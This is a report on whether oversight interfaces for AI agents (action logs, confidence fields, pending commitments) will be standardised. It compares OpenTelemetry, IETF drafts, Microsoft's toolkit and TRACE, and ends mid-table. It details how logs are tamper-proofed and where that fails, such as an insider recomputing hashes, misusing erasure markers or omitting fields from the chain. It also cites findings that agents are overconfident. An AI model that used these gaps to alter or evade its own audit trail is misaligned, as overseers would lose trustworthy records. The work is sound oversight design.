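# Will oversight interfaces for AI agents be standardised? Network effects, incumbents, standards bodies and regulators

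## Background: what an oversight interface is and how a format becomes a standard

An AI agent is an AI system that acts in other systems over many steps, such as by calling software tools, sending messages or placing orders. Companies that use agents need an overseer who can question, pause or correct them. The overseer may be a person, a team or a monitoring program. How much the overseer can see depends on the oversight interface, which is the set of data formats and connections through which an agent shows what it has done and what it intends to do.

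Three kinds of record matter here. An action log lists an agent's actions in time order, with who authorised them and what resulted. An uncertainty annotation is a field that gives the likelihood that an agent's claim or action is right, and how that likelihood was estimated. A pending commitment is an unfinished task that the agent has undertaken to do or has set in motion, and that may still be reversible.

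A company that buys all its agents from one supplier can read these records in that supplier's format. A company with several suppliers needs either a common format or adapters, which are programs that translate one format into another. It is not yet clear whether common formats will be widely adopted, and the answer may differ by type of record.

### One order, three agents

An imaginary furniture maker runs agents from three suppliers. One agent buys timber, another buys fittings such as screws and hinges, and a third pays invoices. At 16:00 on a Tuesday, the timber agent accepts a merchant's offer and orders €40,000 of timber. The merchant's terms let the buyer cancel free of charge for 24 hours. Overnight, the invoice agent schedules the payment for noon on Wednesday. When the overseer arrives at 9:00 on Wednesday and sees the unusually large purchase, there are seven hours left to cancel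 the order and three to stop the payment.

Stripe's *Agentic Commerce Protocol* documentation describes an open standard that Stripe, OpenAI and Meta created so that agents can complete purchases for buyers.

An action log can list the right event and still do little to help an overseer understand what happened. *Auditable Agents* (2026) describes an agent that queries a database. The log records the call but not the query or the data returned, so an auditor cannot reconstruct the action. For the furniture maker, the equivalent would be a line reading "order placed, 16:00" with no price, quantity or merchant. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) proposes that an action record connect the original request, the agent's permissions, the relevant policy, the tool call, the data involved, the time, and any validation or escalation. It also recommends that the view for users put consequential steps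 and the current state first, which matters at 9:00, when the order may be one line among several hundred.

The overseer also wants to know how sure the agent was that this was a good offer. A bare "0.9" in the record would not be enough, because it could be the agent's own guess or a success rate from past orders. The overseer needs to know what can still be stopped, which involves two agents from two suppliers. If the overseer cancelled the timber but the payment still went out at noon, the company would have to seek a refund.

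### Moving the data, naming the fields, meaning the same thing

Suppliers can agree on a format for their records at three levels. At the most basic level, they agree on how to send the records, so that these reach the overseer's screen complete and in order. At the next level, they agree on field names, so that every supplier puts the time under "timestamp" and the outcome under "status", and software can sort and search all the records at once. At the highest level, they agree on meaning, so that the same word in the same field means the same thing in every supplier's records.

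*Beyond Message Passing* (Yuan, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) sorts the protocols that agents use to communicate along these lines, into communication, syntactic and semantic layers. It compares 18 protocols, based mainly on official specifications rather than software in use. Thirteen explicitly support transport, and most also specify message structure reasonably well. Support for shared meaning is sparse, and only a few protocols, such as Google's Agent-to-Agent protocol (A2A), offer relatively explicit ways to clarify a request, align context or verify a result. These protocols are designed to carry messages between agents and tools, not to keep records for an overseer. This gap still affects those records, because a log will often copy its status values directly from the protocol the agent was using.

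The status "completed" is an example. The timber agent might place its orders through a tool that follows *Tasks*, an extension to the Model Context Protocol, the format Anthropic introduced in 2024 for connecting AI models to outside tools. The fittings agent might buy under the Agentic Commerce Protocol's *Checkout lifecycle*. Both send structured text over ordinary web connections, with "completed" in a field named "status", so the overseer sees two identical green ticks.

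For the fittings, the tick means that the payment succeeded and an order exists. For the timber, it means only that the request finished and a result is available, and the specification includes results that carry an error flag. If the merchant's system had returned "credit limit exceeded", the task would still count as completed, but the €40,000 order would not exist. The overseer would draw a false conclusion even though the two systems agree on transport and field names.

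The Universal Commerce Protocol (UCP), another format for purchases by agents, defines the same word in its *Checkout Capability* specification. Google Cloud's *REST Resource* reference also defines it in its list of task states.

| Format | What "completed" means | What the overseer still has to find out |
|---|---|---|
| Model Context Protocol | The request ran to its end and a result is available, even if the tool reported an error | Whether an order exists |
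| Agentic Commerce Protocol | Payment succeeded and an order exists | Whether the merchant's terms still allow cancellation |
| UCP | The order went through successfully | Whether the merchant's terms still allow cancellation |
| Google Cloud | The task finished successfully | What counted as success, and whether anyone can undo it |

The two shopping formats are nearly the same, presumably because a checkout ends in the same event whichever format describes it. Problems arise when a general format for tool calls has to work with a format designed for a single industry.

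An adapter can repair some of this. One line of code can reconcile the Model Context Protocol's status "cancelled" with the Agentic Commerce Protocol's "canceled". An adapter can use the error flag only if the timber agent's log kept the whole result along with the status. No adapter can recover the 24-hour window from these status values alone, because none of the four definitions covers it. The commerce rules could also mislead. Nobody can cancel a completed checkout session under those rules, but the merchant's terms for the order are separate. An overseer who confused the two would decide at 9:00 that it was already too late to cancel the order.

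Stopping a task raises the same difficulty. Say the invoice agent runs the noon payment as a Model Context Protocol task and the overseer sends a request to cancel it. The server has to acknowledge the request but does not have to stop the work, and the task may still end as "completed". The program that sent the request may delete its own record of the task immediately, without checking the outcome. An overseer who reads the acknowledgement as "stopped" may later find that the payment went through.

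Meanings also change between versions of a single format. *Handle long-running MCP tool calls with the MCP Tasks extension* (Vaswani, 2026) compares the November 2025 and July 2026 versions. A cancellation request returned the state of the task in the earlier version but returns only an acknowledgement in the later one. Two suppliers using different versions could both follow the protocol and still give the overseer different grounds for believing that a payment had stopped.

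It is not obvious how much of this a general standard could fix, but one experiment gives a hint. *A Layered Protocol Architecture for the Internet of Agents* (Fleming, Muscariello and colleagues, 2025) compared a model that guesses at unclear requests with one that checks each part of a request and asks about whatever is unresolved. On ambiguous general-knowledge questions, checking and asking raised accuracy from 33% to 51%, but only to 35% when the researchers withheld the list of possible readings. On flight bookings that left out the choice of airline, accuracy rose from zero to 72%, with or without the list. So a program can notice a missing detail without knowing much about the subject, but it needs knowledge of the field to choose between several readings. The test was generous because a simulated user always answered correctly, and the researchers ran it only once.

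If the same holds for oversight records, general software could flag that the timber order has no cancellation deadline. People who know the timber trade would still have to decide what "completed" or "reversible" means for such an order.

### Three routes to a standard

A format becomes a de facto standard when it spreads through use, without any formal decision. HTTP, the protocol that carries web pages, began this way. Fleming and colleagues describe it as an ad hoc answer to a gap in the older internet protocols, which had to take on new functions as the web grew. The purchase format written by Stripe, OpenAI and Meta could become a standard this way if enough merchants and agent makers adopt it. Such formats can develop quickly. The Tasks feature went from experiment to official extension in the eight months that Vaswani covers.

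A consensus standard is a text that the members of a standards body agree on under its voting or consensus rules. Ecma International, which sets information technology standards, published one for agents in 2025, the Natural Language Interaction Protocol. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which maintains many of the internet's basic protocols, is working on something closer to oversight. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (2026) cites a draft from one of its working groups under which people should be able to "reconstruct agent behavior and authorization context after execution". The furniture maker could then establish on Wednesday what the timber agent did on Tuesday and what authority it had to spend €40,000.

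The third route is law. A government can write a format into its rules, or it can demand a result and leave the format to others. The European Union's AI Act does the latter. Article 12 requires high-risk AI systems to record events automatically, and Article 14 requires a design that lets people oversee the system while it is in use. Article 26 obliges the deployer, the organisation that puts the system to use, to assign that oversight to people with the competence and authority for it. *Agentic process evidence* (2026) points out that none of these texts defines a format for an agent session. It also stresses that keeping a log and making a system overseeable are separate duties. A company could hold three complete logs in three incompatible formats and satisfy the wording on logging, while its overseer still could not work out before noon which payment to stop. (An agent that buys timber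 would probably not count as high-risk in any case.)

Formats often become standards by a combination of routes. HTTP started informally, and the IETF now publishes its specification. In *Aiming for AI Interoperability*, Faveri, Shank and colleagues (2025) distinguish hard law, meaning legislation and regulation, from soft law, such as standards and codes of conduct, and note that governments can write existing standards into their regulations. In Europe, standards are usually linked to law through harmonised standards, which the European Commission requests from a standards body and cites in the EU's Official Journal. Those who follow a harmonised standard are legally presumed to comply with the rules it covers. Faveri and colleagues also distinguish regulatory interoperability, where the rules of different countries are consistent, from technical interoperability, where the systems connect.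 Two countries could adopt identical logging requirements and still end up with logs that no single program can read.

Whichever route a format takes, publishing it does not ensure that people will use it. In 2002 the Foundation for Intelligent Physical Agents published FIPA-ACL, a message format for an earlier generation of software agents. It covered speech acts such as informing, requesting and proposing, and had a field for naming the vocabulary that a message used. Fleming and colleagues judge that it failed, partly because its formal vocabularies were cumbersome and partly because the field only named a vocabulary, so two agents with different vocabularies had no way to reconcile them. Yuan and colleagues similarly describe agent standards built for the web in the same period as expressive but brittle, costly to engineer and little used.

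An active format can be available without being in use. For example, Tasks is an optional extension of the Model Context Protocol, and a server is not allowed to return a task unless the program making the request has declared support for the extension. Its publication in July 2026 therefore did not by itself give overseers any task records. A fair test of adoption would measure what share of working agents write their records in a format, and whether they write them correctly.

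### Where the demand for shared records came from

*Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell and colleagues, January 2024) made an early and detailed case for agent records. It argued that governing agents requires visibility, which it defined as information about "where, why, how, and by whom" they are used. It assessed three ways to get this information: identifiers that show which agent is involved in an interaction, real-time monitoring, and activity logs for later investigation.

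Several of their reasons for logging concern groups of agents. Investigators might combine logs to see how a malfunction spreads between agents, or to follow a task that one agent has taken over from another. They also saw value in logs from both sides of a transaction, because the deployer's logs may better show how a tool affects the agent's behaviour, while the tool provider's logs may show more about the tool's own impacts. In the timber case, the merchant's order book would show at once whether the order exists.

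Chan and colleagues were cautious about collecting all this. More detailed logs cost more to keep, take more expertise to analyse and reveal more about the people behind the agents. If an agent does a large part of someone's work, its log is close to a record of that person. Some business customers already bought access to language models on the condition that the provider kept no logs. The paper therefore offered a range of options, with more intrusive collection for riskier uses, and did not call for immediate adoption.

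By 2026 logging had gone from optional to expected, at least on paper. That May, Singapore convened AI developers, academics and government bodies to agree on priorities for AI safety research, and the resulting consensus drew on more than 100 contributors from 13 countries. A companion report on agents sets out ten principles for managing their risks. One is auditability, which means that authorised parties must be able to reconstruct and verify an agent's decisions and actions, during and after its work. None of this is binding, and the report describes its findings as exploratory.

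The report divides the work between agent developers and deployers. Developers should build logging that captures inputs, tool calls and their parameters, outputs, outcomes and traces of the agent's reasoning, and an interface where users can inspect what the agent did for them. Deployers should adapt the logging to their own setting, protect the logs against tampering, and use them for alerts and incident response. Under a separate principle on making agents understandable, the report calls for cross-industry conventions on how agents explain their actions to users, other agents and the cloud services that host them.

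When several agents work together, the report gives the job of keeping their audit trails coherent to whoever runs the orchestration layer, the software that coordinates the agents. In the timber case, that is most likely the furniture maker, which did not write the three log formats and cannot change them.

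## Defining the action log and comparing the candidate formats

The overseer who arrives at 9:00 on Wednesday was not there when the timber agent placed its order. To reconstruct what happened, the overseer needs eight things from the action log:

- the agent that acted, and its version
- the principal, meaning the person or organisation it acted for (here, the purchasing manager)
- its authority, such as permission to spend up to €50,000 on one order until the end of the month
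- the tool it used, here the merchant's ordering system
- the arguments it gave the tool: the merchant, the timber, the quantity and the price
- the result, including the order number and the terms for cancelling
- the time
- a link to the previous step, so that the overseer can follow the order back to the request behind it and forward to the payment at noon

Several groups have published formats that cover part of this list. None of them requires all eight.

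### The candidates and who is behind them

OpenTelemetry is an open-source project that defines common formats for data about how software is running. Many companies already use it to monitor websites and databases. According to Greptime (2026), a database company, the project formed a group in April 2024 to write "semantic conventions", or agreed field names and values, for generative AI. The group first covered calls to language models and later added agents and tool calls made through the Model Context Protocol (MCP).

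These conventions are unfinished. In June 2026 the project moved them to their own repository so that they could change on a separate schedule. On 21 August they still had the status "Development" and no official release (Wang, 2026, *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions*). Some suppliers have not waited. In October, Anthropic released a public beta of a feature that sends traces of its agents' work to customers' existing monitoring tools (Smith, 2026, *Claude Platform Now Sends Agent Traces Straight to Your Observability Stack*). But support for OpenTelemetry's trace format does not guarantee common field names. Under OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans*, programs written for version 1.36 or earlier should keep using the old names unless the user switches to the new ones.

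Three more candidates are drafts at the IETF. *Agent Audit Trail* (Sharif, 2026) proposes a log format for single actions. *Verifiable Agent Conversation Records* (Birkholz, Heldt and Steele, 2026) proposes one for a whole session with an agent, including its tool calls. *An Architecture for Auditing AI Agent Delegation and Interactions* (Kuehlewind and Birkholz, 2026) describes how to join records from several organisations, and gives sample records with placeholder field names. Sharif works at CyberSecAI, a small company that sponsors the first draft and has a related interest, because every Agent Audit Trail record must state a "trust level" and Sharif defines those levels in another draft. Kuehlewind works for Ericsson and Birkholz for Fraunhofer SIT, a German research institute.

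All three are individual drafts, which anyone can submit and which the IETF does not endorse. The IETF's page for the first version of Sharif's draft lists no responsible director and no intended status as a published standard, so the "Standards Track" label at the top of the draft is only the author's hope. A draft lapses after six months unless a new version replaces it, and the IETF asks people to cite it only as "work in progress". The February version of the conversation format ran until 29 August 2026 and the May version of the architecture until 19 November. The August version of Agent Audit Trail runs until 19 February 2027.

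Companies lead the other two efforts. Microsoft's *AGT Audit and Compliance Specification*, a draft of version 1.0, is part of the Agent Governance Toolkit, which checks agents' actions against policies and logs the decisions. TRACE is a format for signed records that rely on security features in computer chips. OPAQUE, which sells technology of this kind, developed it with support from AMD, Intel, Microsoft and the Technology Innovation Institute, according to Poireault (2026), in *Linux Foundation Introduces TRACE Standard for AI Runtime Evidence*. The Linux Foundation now governs the specification, and the Coalition for Secure AI hosts the technical work. Poireault gives a figure of nearly 135,000 downloads of its software library in ten weeks. That is a sign of interest but does not measure use. (There are also formal standards projects on AI logging, ISO/IEC 24970 and prEN 18229-1, which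 matter most for compliance with the EU's AI Act.)

MCP supplies much of what ends up in logs, although it is not a log format. A tool call contains the tool's name and arguments, and the reply contains the result. Neither side has to keep these messages. The November 2025 version also lets a server send log messages to the program that called it, each with a severity level and free-form content. These help a developer find faults in the server, but they do not give an overseer a common description of an action, since one server may write "order accepted" where another writes "status 201".

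### What a trace contains by default

OpenTelemetry records each operation as a span, with a start time, an end time and named fields. A span can point to a parent span, and spans with the same trace identifier form a tree called a trace. For the timber order, the top span would have the operation name `invoke_agent`. The spans below it would cover the calls to the language model and the order itself, which would have the operation name `execute_tool`. This gives the overseer the time and the link to the previous step.

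OpenTelemetry always requires only the operation and the model's provider in an `invoke_agent` span, so the overseer cannot count on much else. The provider may be a guess, because the software that writes the span does not always know which company's model a service uses. The agent's name, identifier and version are included if they are available. The recommended fields include token counts and model settings, which help developers control cost and quality. The messages, which contain the arguments and results of tool calls, are opt-in because they are likely to include personal data. The table of fields has no entry for a principal or for the authority behind an action.

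With the default settings, the overseer might therefore learn that the timber agent ran a tool at 16:00 and that it took 1.2 seconds and returned no error. The €40,000 and the merchant's name would be missing. The furniture maker could switch on message content for an agent it runs itself, but if the supplier runs the agent, that choice may be the supplier's.

Sampling is another difficulty, because busy systems often keep only some of their traces. A developer can usually diagnose a slow website from a few hundred requests out of a million, and OpenTelemetry's conventions list fields that can help software decide which traces to keep. A log for oversight has to keep every consequential action, because an overseer is often looking for one unusual order.

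OpenTelemetry is still a reasonable starting point because it already has the tree structure and a large base of monitoring software, and its opt-in messages can hold the whole order. But a buyer who asks only for "OpenTelemetry support" could get very little, and would need to specify which optional fields to fill and which traces to keep.

### Storing the order or only its hash

The IETF drafts differ most in how they record tool-call arguments and results. Birkholz and colleagues require the full input in every tool-call entry and the full output in every result entry. An overseer could read the price, the merchant and the cancellation terms directly, but so could anyone else with access to the log. Chan and colleagues raised this privacy problem in 2024.

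Sharif forbids raw inputs and outputs in the log, which stores their hashes instead. A hash is a short code that a program calculates from data. Changing one character of the data produces a completely different code, and there is no practical way to recover the data from the code. An overseer who already has a copy of the order can use the hash to check that the agent sent exactly that order, but an overseer without a copy cannot learn what the order said from the hash.

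Under Sharif's draft, a company that wants the raw data must keep it in a separate system and link it to the log by record number. The draft does not define a format for that system, so all three of the furniture maker's suppliers could adopt Agent Audit Trail and still keep the information the overseer most needs at 9:00 in three incompatible systems.

TRACE condenses the record further. The sample in *TRACE v0.1*, for an agent that processes payments, records three tool calls as a single hash and the number 3. An auditor might use this to check a transcript kept elsewhere, but it would not help an overseer find one suspicious purchase.

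Microsoft's toolkit allows more detail but requires little of it. The hash of the arguments, the field for additional data and the outcome field are all optional, and the outcome defaults to "success". A reader who sees "success" cannot tell whether a program confirmed that the order went through or left the field alone.

### Who asked, and with what permission

Most of these formats are weakest on principal and authority, probably because permission comes from login systems and company policies outside the agent. The program that writes the log may never receive that information. Under MCP, for example, a remote server usually receives an access token with the connection, separately from the tool's name and arguments.

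The sample action record by Kuehlewind and Birkholz is the only one with named fields for both. It states which agent acted, on whose behalf, with what scope of permission, and when that permission expires. They also propose separate records for conversations with users, for delegation from one party to another, and for changes in permission. If the purchasing manager lowered the spending limit at 8:00 on Wednesday, the record of permission changes would let the overseer establish what the limit had been at 16:00 on Tuesday. But the sample permission, "calendar.write", specifies only a type of action, and a permission to purchase would also need to express an amount. The sample record also has no arguments or result.

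Other formats record only part of this information. Agent Audit Trail can record how the agent logged in and which policy governed a decision, but it has no field for the person the agent acted for. Microsoft's format has optional fields for the approver and the policy version. In the format by Birkholz and colleagues, the purchasing manager's request might appear in the conversation text, but there is no dedicated field to search.

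Linking the order to the payment is also harder than linking two steps by one agent. Sharif gives every session its own chain of records, and suggests lining up different agents' logs by the times when one agent delegated work to another. The timber agent never delegated anything to the invoice agent, so there may be no such time. Kuehlewind and Birkholz would have every participant pass on a shared trace identifier. Existing web standards provide a way to do this, though they would need additions for identity and permission. The identifier can reveal the shape of a company's internal workflow to outsiders, so Kuehlewind and Birkholz suggest replacing the details with an opaque code when a request leaves the company. The merchant would see the code, and only the furniture maker could connect it to the people and agents behind the order.

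| Format | Agent | Principal | Authority | Tool | Arguments | Result | Time | Previous step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenTelemetry | If available | No | No | Yes | Opt-in | Opt-in | Yes | Yes |
| Sharif's Agent Audit Trail | Yes | No | Partly | Yes | Hash | Hash and outcome | Yes | Within a session |
| Birkholz and colleagues' conversation records | Model only | No | No | Yes | In full | In full | Optional | By position in the list |
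| Kuehlewind and Birkholz's sample action record | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Microsoft's toolkit | Yes | Approver, optional | Optional | Yes | Hash, optional | Optional | Yes | In chained logs |
| *TRACE v0.1* | Yes | No | Hash of the policy | Number of calls | One hash for all calls | One hash for all calls | Of the whole record | No |

An overseer could get nearly everything on the list by combining the conversation format's full inputs and outputs with the auditing architecture's identity and permission fields. No sponsor has yet published that combination as a finished standard.

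### Hash chaining

A log is weak evidence if someone can edit it without leaving a sign. Sharif and Microsoft both address this with hash chaining, which ties each record to the one before it. In Sharif's version, the software that writes the log does the following:

1. It takes the complete previous record.
2. It arranges the record in a fixed layout, so that every program gets the same sequence of bytes from it.
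3. It calculates a hash of those bytes with a standard method, SHA-256.
4. It stores the hash in the new record, in a field called `prev_hash`.

For record number N, this gives:

`prev_hash(N) = hex(SHA-256(JCS(record(N−1))))`

Here JCS is the fixed layout and "hex" means writing the result as 64 characters. The first record has no predecessor, so its field is empty.

Suppose the furniture maker cancels the timber at 17:00 on Wednesday, an hour too late. Someone then changes the order's logged time from 16:00 to 18:00 to make the cancellation look valid. A checking program recalculates the hash of the altered record, finds that it does not match the hash stored in the next record, and reports a break.

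A person who controls the whole log could get around this by recalculating every later hash. The chain therefore needs an anchor that this person cannot change, such as a signature made with someone else's key or a copy of the final hash in another organisation's system. Sharif makes signatures optional and only recommends storing a hash of each session in a separate system that allows nothing but additions, so a company could follow the format's mandatory rules without doing either.

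The protection also depends on which fields go into the hash. In version 1.0, Microsoft hashes nine fields but leaves out the approver, the policy version and the hash of the arguments, so someone could replace the approver's identity without breaking the chain. Microsoft acknowledges this in the specification and plans to include these fields in version 1.1. It left them out of version 1.0 so that existing logs would still pass their checks.

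Privacy law can also give a person the right to have data erased. The company must then remove the contents of a record, which changes the record's hash. Sharif proposes leaving a marker that contains the old hash, so that a checker can accept the gap. A dishonest insider could use the same method to erase an awkward record, although the marker would show that something had been there.

A chain cannot reveal an action that nobody recorded. Microsoft's event processor deletes the oldest waiting events if its queue fills up, so that logging never delays an agent. It counts the deleted events, but an overseer cannot recover them from the count. Agents may also fail to record their own actions. Sharif lets agents with weak proof of identity write their own logs, but recommends that a separate component, such as a gateway that all their requests pass through, write the logs for agents with stronger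 proof. Kuehlewind and Birkholz similarly say that an agent's own log is useful for monitoring, but that an outside party needs better evidence if the agent's conduct is in dispute.

The timing of a record also matters. For high-risk systems, Sharif requires one record before any payment and another afterwards. The earlier record shows that a check came before the money moved. Both records use the word "success", which means in the first that the agent had permission to proceed and in the second that the action worked. An overseer who missed the field that separates the two could mistake an approval for a completed payment, the same confusion that "completed" caused between formats. In the draft's own example, a record supposedly written before a call to a sanctions-checking tool already contains the call's duration, 145 milliseconds.

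### Hardware attestation

Hash chaining protects records after a program has written them. It does not show which program that was. Hardware attestation addresses this by having a computer chip produce signed evidence about the software running on it. The IETF's *RATS Arch & Terms* (2020) describes the basic method, and TRACE applies it to agents roughly as follows:

1. The agent's software runs in a protected area of memory that even the cloud company's administrators cannot read.
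2. A trusted component in the hardware calculates a hash of the software, called a measurement.
3. The hardware signs the measurement with a key that it keeps protected.
4. A verifier checks the signature and compares the measurement with the value for the approved software.
5. A signed record combines the outcome with the agent's identity, the model, a hash of the policy and a hash of the tool calls. A public register that only allows additions then stores an entry for it.

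The record uses the token format defined in *The Entity Attestation Token (EAT)*, by Lundblade, Mandyam and colleagues. Unlike the individual drafts, EAT is a Proposed Standard that has been through the IETF's consensus process. TRACE is therefore built on a more established format than its version number suggests, although its agent-specific fields are still new.

A TRACE record could show the furniture maker that the invoice agent ran the approved software, not a modified copy, under the approved payment policy. This is valuable if the agent runs on a supplier's computers. However, the evidence requires suitable chips, so an agent on an ordinary server cannot produce it. The first version supports certain technologies from Intel, AMD and Nvidia.

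OPAQUE's chief executive told the press that general adoption of TRACE would let people prove what AI agents "actually did". The sample record supports a narrower claim, that a transcript of tool calls is the original, provided someone kept it. The record cannot prove that the merchant accepted the order, because the merchant's computer is outside the protected area.

### The timber order in two formats

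The practical effect of these choices is easiest to see by writing out the same purchase twice. In the format by Birkholz and colleagues, the order and the merchant's reply might look like this:

```json
{ "type": "tool-call", "name": "place_order", "call-id": "c-17",
  "timestamp": "2026-12-01T16:00:00+01:00",
  "input": { "merchant": "Example Timber", "item": "oak boards",
             "price_eur": 40000 } }

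{ "type": "tool-result", "call-id": "c-17", "status": "success",
  "output": { "order_number": "2281",
              "free_cancellation_until": "2026-12-02T16:00:00+01:00" } }
```

In Sharif's format, with the long identifiers and hashes shortened, the order becomes:

```json
{ "record_id": "5d0c...", "timestamp": "2026-12-01T16:00:00+01:00",
  "agent_id": "urn:agent:timber.example", "agent_version": "3.2.0",
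  "session_id": "91be...", "action_type": "tool_call",
  "action_detail": { "tool_name": "place_order",
                     "parameters_hash": "c41f..." },
  "outcome": "success", "trust_level": "L1",
  "record_phase": "post_execution",
  "parent_record_id": "07aa...", "prev_hash": "e93b..." }
```

Another record would contain a hash of the merchant's reply. An adapter that translates the conversation format into Agent Audit Trail has to remove the merchant, the item, the order number and the cancellation deadline. It might keep the price, because Sharif's draft has an optional field for the estimated cost of an action and uses it for a £500 payment in an example. The overseer would then see that the agent had successfully spent €40,000, but not that there were seven hours left to cancel.

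Translating in the other direction loses different information. The conversation format identifies the model and its provider but has no standard field for an individual agent, so `urn:agent:timber.example` has no obvious place. The trust level and the note that the program wrote the record after the action have no obvious place either. An adapter could copy these values into extra fields, which the format permits, but another supplier's software would not be able to interpret them.

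Neither version records the purchasing manager or the spending limit, so an adapter would have to get them from another source, such as the company's login system.

Translating a log in either direction weakens its tamper evidence. A signature or chained hash applies to the exact bytes of the original record, and translation changes those bytes, so someone who receives only the translated log cannot check it against the original signature. The furniture maker would have to keep both versions, and an auditor would need to trust the adapter or repeat the translation. Adapters may therefore be good enough for an overseer who wants one readable screen at 9:00, but they are a poorer substitute for a common format when the log has to serve as evidence in a dispute with a supplier.

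### What a common format leaves unsolved

Even a log with all eight fields can be wrong. Suppose the merchant's system accepts the timber order, but its reply gets lost. The agent records a timeout, tries again and receives a confirmation. Its log now shows one failed order and one successful one, but the merchant has accepted two orders, for €80,000 in total. A hash chain would protect the log from later changes, and a hardware signature would show that approved software produced it, but the log would still be wrong about how much timber is on its way.

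The overseer can discover the second order only by checking the merchant's records or the bank account. For this reason, Kuehlewind and Birkholz want the outside service to record the request as it arrived, independently of what the agent reports. They accept that this fails if the service refuses to keep a record or if everyone involved colludes. This arrangement also gives the merchant a say in whether the furniture maker can oversee its own agents properly.

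Missing records add up quickly as well. The timber purchase might pass through five systems: the timber agent, the furniture maker's gateway, the merchant's ordering system, the invoice agent and the bank. Say each logs its step properly 90% of the time, and failures in one system are independent of failures in the others. The chance that the whole chain is complete is:

0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.9⁵ ≈ 0.59

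So about four purchases in ten would have at least one gap, although every system looks fairly reliable by itself. With ten systems, only 35% of the chains would be complete.

Treating the failures as independent is a simplification. The share of complete chains could range from 50%, if no two failures coincided, to 90%, if the same network fault caused all of them at once. If failures are independent, each of the five systems would have to log properly about 99% of the time for 95% of the chains to be complete.

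Tests of what the system actually writes could help bring it from 90% to 99%, which publishing a format does not do. OpenTelemetry's Weaver tool can check output against the project's conventions. OpenTelemetry's *Building an Agent Harness for OTel Instrumentation with GenAI Semantic Conventions* (2026) describes a trial in which AI agents add the logging code to other software, Weaver checks the results, and engineers review the plan and the code. The project began the trial because adding this code by hand for every new framework takes a lot of engineering time. If the approach works, careful logging could take less of that time. Weaver can detect misnamed fields, but a log that passes this check may still contain false values.

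Having both sides record each step would also help. If each side independently logs a step 90% of the time, both miss it only 1% of the time. If either record is enough to reconstruct the step, the chance of a complete five-step chain rises from 59% to 0.99⁵, or about 95%. The overseer benefits only if it can match the two sides' records, which requires a shared identifier and a merchant willing to hand over its records.

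## Defining uncertainty annotations and pending commitments

Someone who doubts an entry in an action log can often check it against another source, such as the merchant's order book or a bank statement. Uncertainty annotations and pending commitments are harder to check, because a single outcome rarely proves a probability wrong and a pending commitment concerns things that have not happened yet. Suppliers could easily agree to call one field "confidence" and the other "status", but the furniture maker's overseer could still misread both.

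### What "0.9" refers to

Suppose the timber agent's record gives a confidence of 0.9 for the €40,000 order. This could be the probability that the merchant would accept the order, that no other merchant was cheaper, that the timber will arrive on time, or that the purchasing manager will be satisfied with the whole purchase. These probabilities could be very different.

Researchers also define the confidence figure in different ways. Most earlier methods for training models to report confidence used the probability that a single answer or step was correct. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (Hathidara, 2026) uses the probability that the whole task will succeed. Several routes can lead to the same goal, so there may be no single correct step to measure against.

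An overseer cannot reliably get from one definition to the other by multiplying, as Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, show. Say the timber agent and the invoice agent each have a 90% chance of doing their own step correctly. The chance that both steps are correct is:

`Pr(both) = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1−p₁))√(p₂(1−p₂)) = 0.81 + 0.09ρ`

Here ρ is the correlation between the two outcomes, which is 0 if they are unrelated and 1 if the agents always succeed or fail together. The answer is 81% if the errors are unrelated, but it could be anything from 80% to 90% depending on ρ. The range widens with more steps, as it did for the purchase that passed through five systems.

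### Four ways to get the number

The simplest method is to ask the model how confident it is. This is cheap and works with any supplier's model.

A second method uses token probabilities. A language model writes text in small pieces called tokens, and calculates a probability for each piece it might write next. Software can turn these probabilities into a score, but the score partly reflects the choice of words, because the model divides its probability between phrasings of the same answer, such as "Paris" and "It's Paris". Many suppliers also don't disclose these probabilities, so *Last Step Matters* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested only models with downloadable weights.

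The third method is to run the same task several times and measure how often the results agree. Li and colleagues used eight runs per task, which takes eight times as much computation as a single run. The timber agent could repeat its choice of merchant to compare the results, but it should place the order only once.

Finally, an outside evaluator can judge the work. This could be a person, a test program or another model. (OpenTelemetry's conventions have a field for evaluation results.)

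Li and colleagues compared the first three methods on difficult research questions, most of which required web searches. They measured how often a successful run scored higher than a failed one, where 50% is no better than chance. On this measure, the model's stated confidence at the end of the task averaged 85%. It did better than token probabilities, and better than agreement between runs on two of the three sets of questions. In tests by Lin and colleagues, however, stated confidence did not consistently beat a simple baseline that used only the number of steps the agent had taken.

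A standard therefore has no obvious reason to require one method. It does need to record which method produced the number.

### Calibration

A set of probabilities is calibrated if things given a probability of 70% happen 70% of the time, and so on for every other value. Lin and colleagues write this as:

`Pr(Y = 1 | c = p) = p`

Here c is the reported confidence, and Y is 1 if the agent was right and 0 if it was wrong.

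Suppose the timber agent and the fittings agent each report a confidence of 0.9 on 1,000 actions. The timber agent is right 900 times and the fittings agent 700 times, but their records look equally good until somebody counts the errors. The overseer's rule sends any action with a confidence below 0.8 to a human. No action falls below that limit, so the rule lets through 100 errors by the timber agent and 300 by the fittings agent.

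Two common measures compare an agent's stated confidence with its results. Expected calibration error groups predictions with similar confidence, finds the gap in each group between the average confidence and the share that were right, and averages the gaps, weighted by group size. The timber agent's error is 0 and the fittings agent's is 0.2. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the confidence and the outcome, so lower is better. The timber agent scores 0.09 and the fittings agent 0.25, the same as an agent that always gave a confidence of 0.5.

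The furniture maker could correct the fittings agent's figure from 0.9 to 0.7, which would make it calibrated. But the rule would then send all 1,000 actions to a human, who would have to read 700 good ones to find the 300 bad ones. To be useful, the figure also has to be higher for good actions than for bad ones.

### How well calibrated agents are

Recent experiments have mostly found agents to be overconfident, by widely varying amounts.

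In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) gave agents 100 tasks that required changes to real software. A second agent built on the same model then reviewed each change and estimated the probability that it worked. *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (2026) describes a similar test in mathematics, in which a model chose 87 open conjectures and estimated its chances of settling them.

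*Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (Sánchez, 2026) tested agents from six companies on 41 questions about a collection of invented financial documents, with three runs per question. In one version the agents saw only the relevant documents, and in the other they had to find them among many more. The table gives results from the harder version for two of the models, counting only answers with a stated confidence of 90 or more.

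| Task | Model | Average confidence | Share right | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
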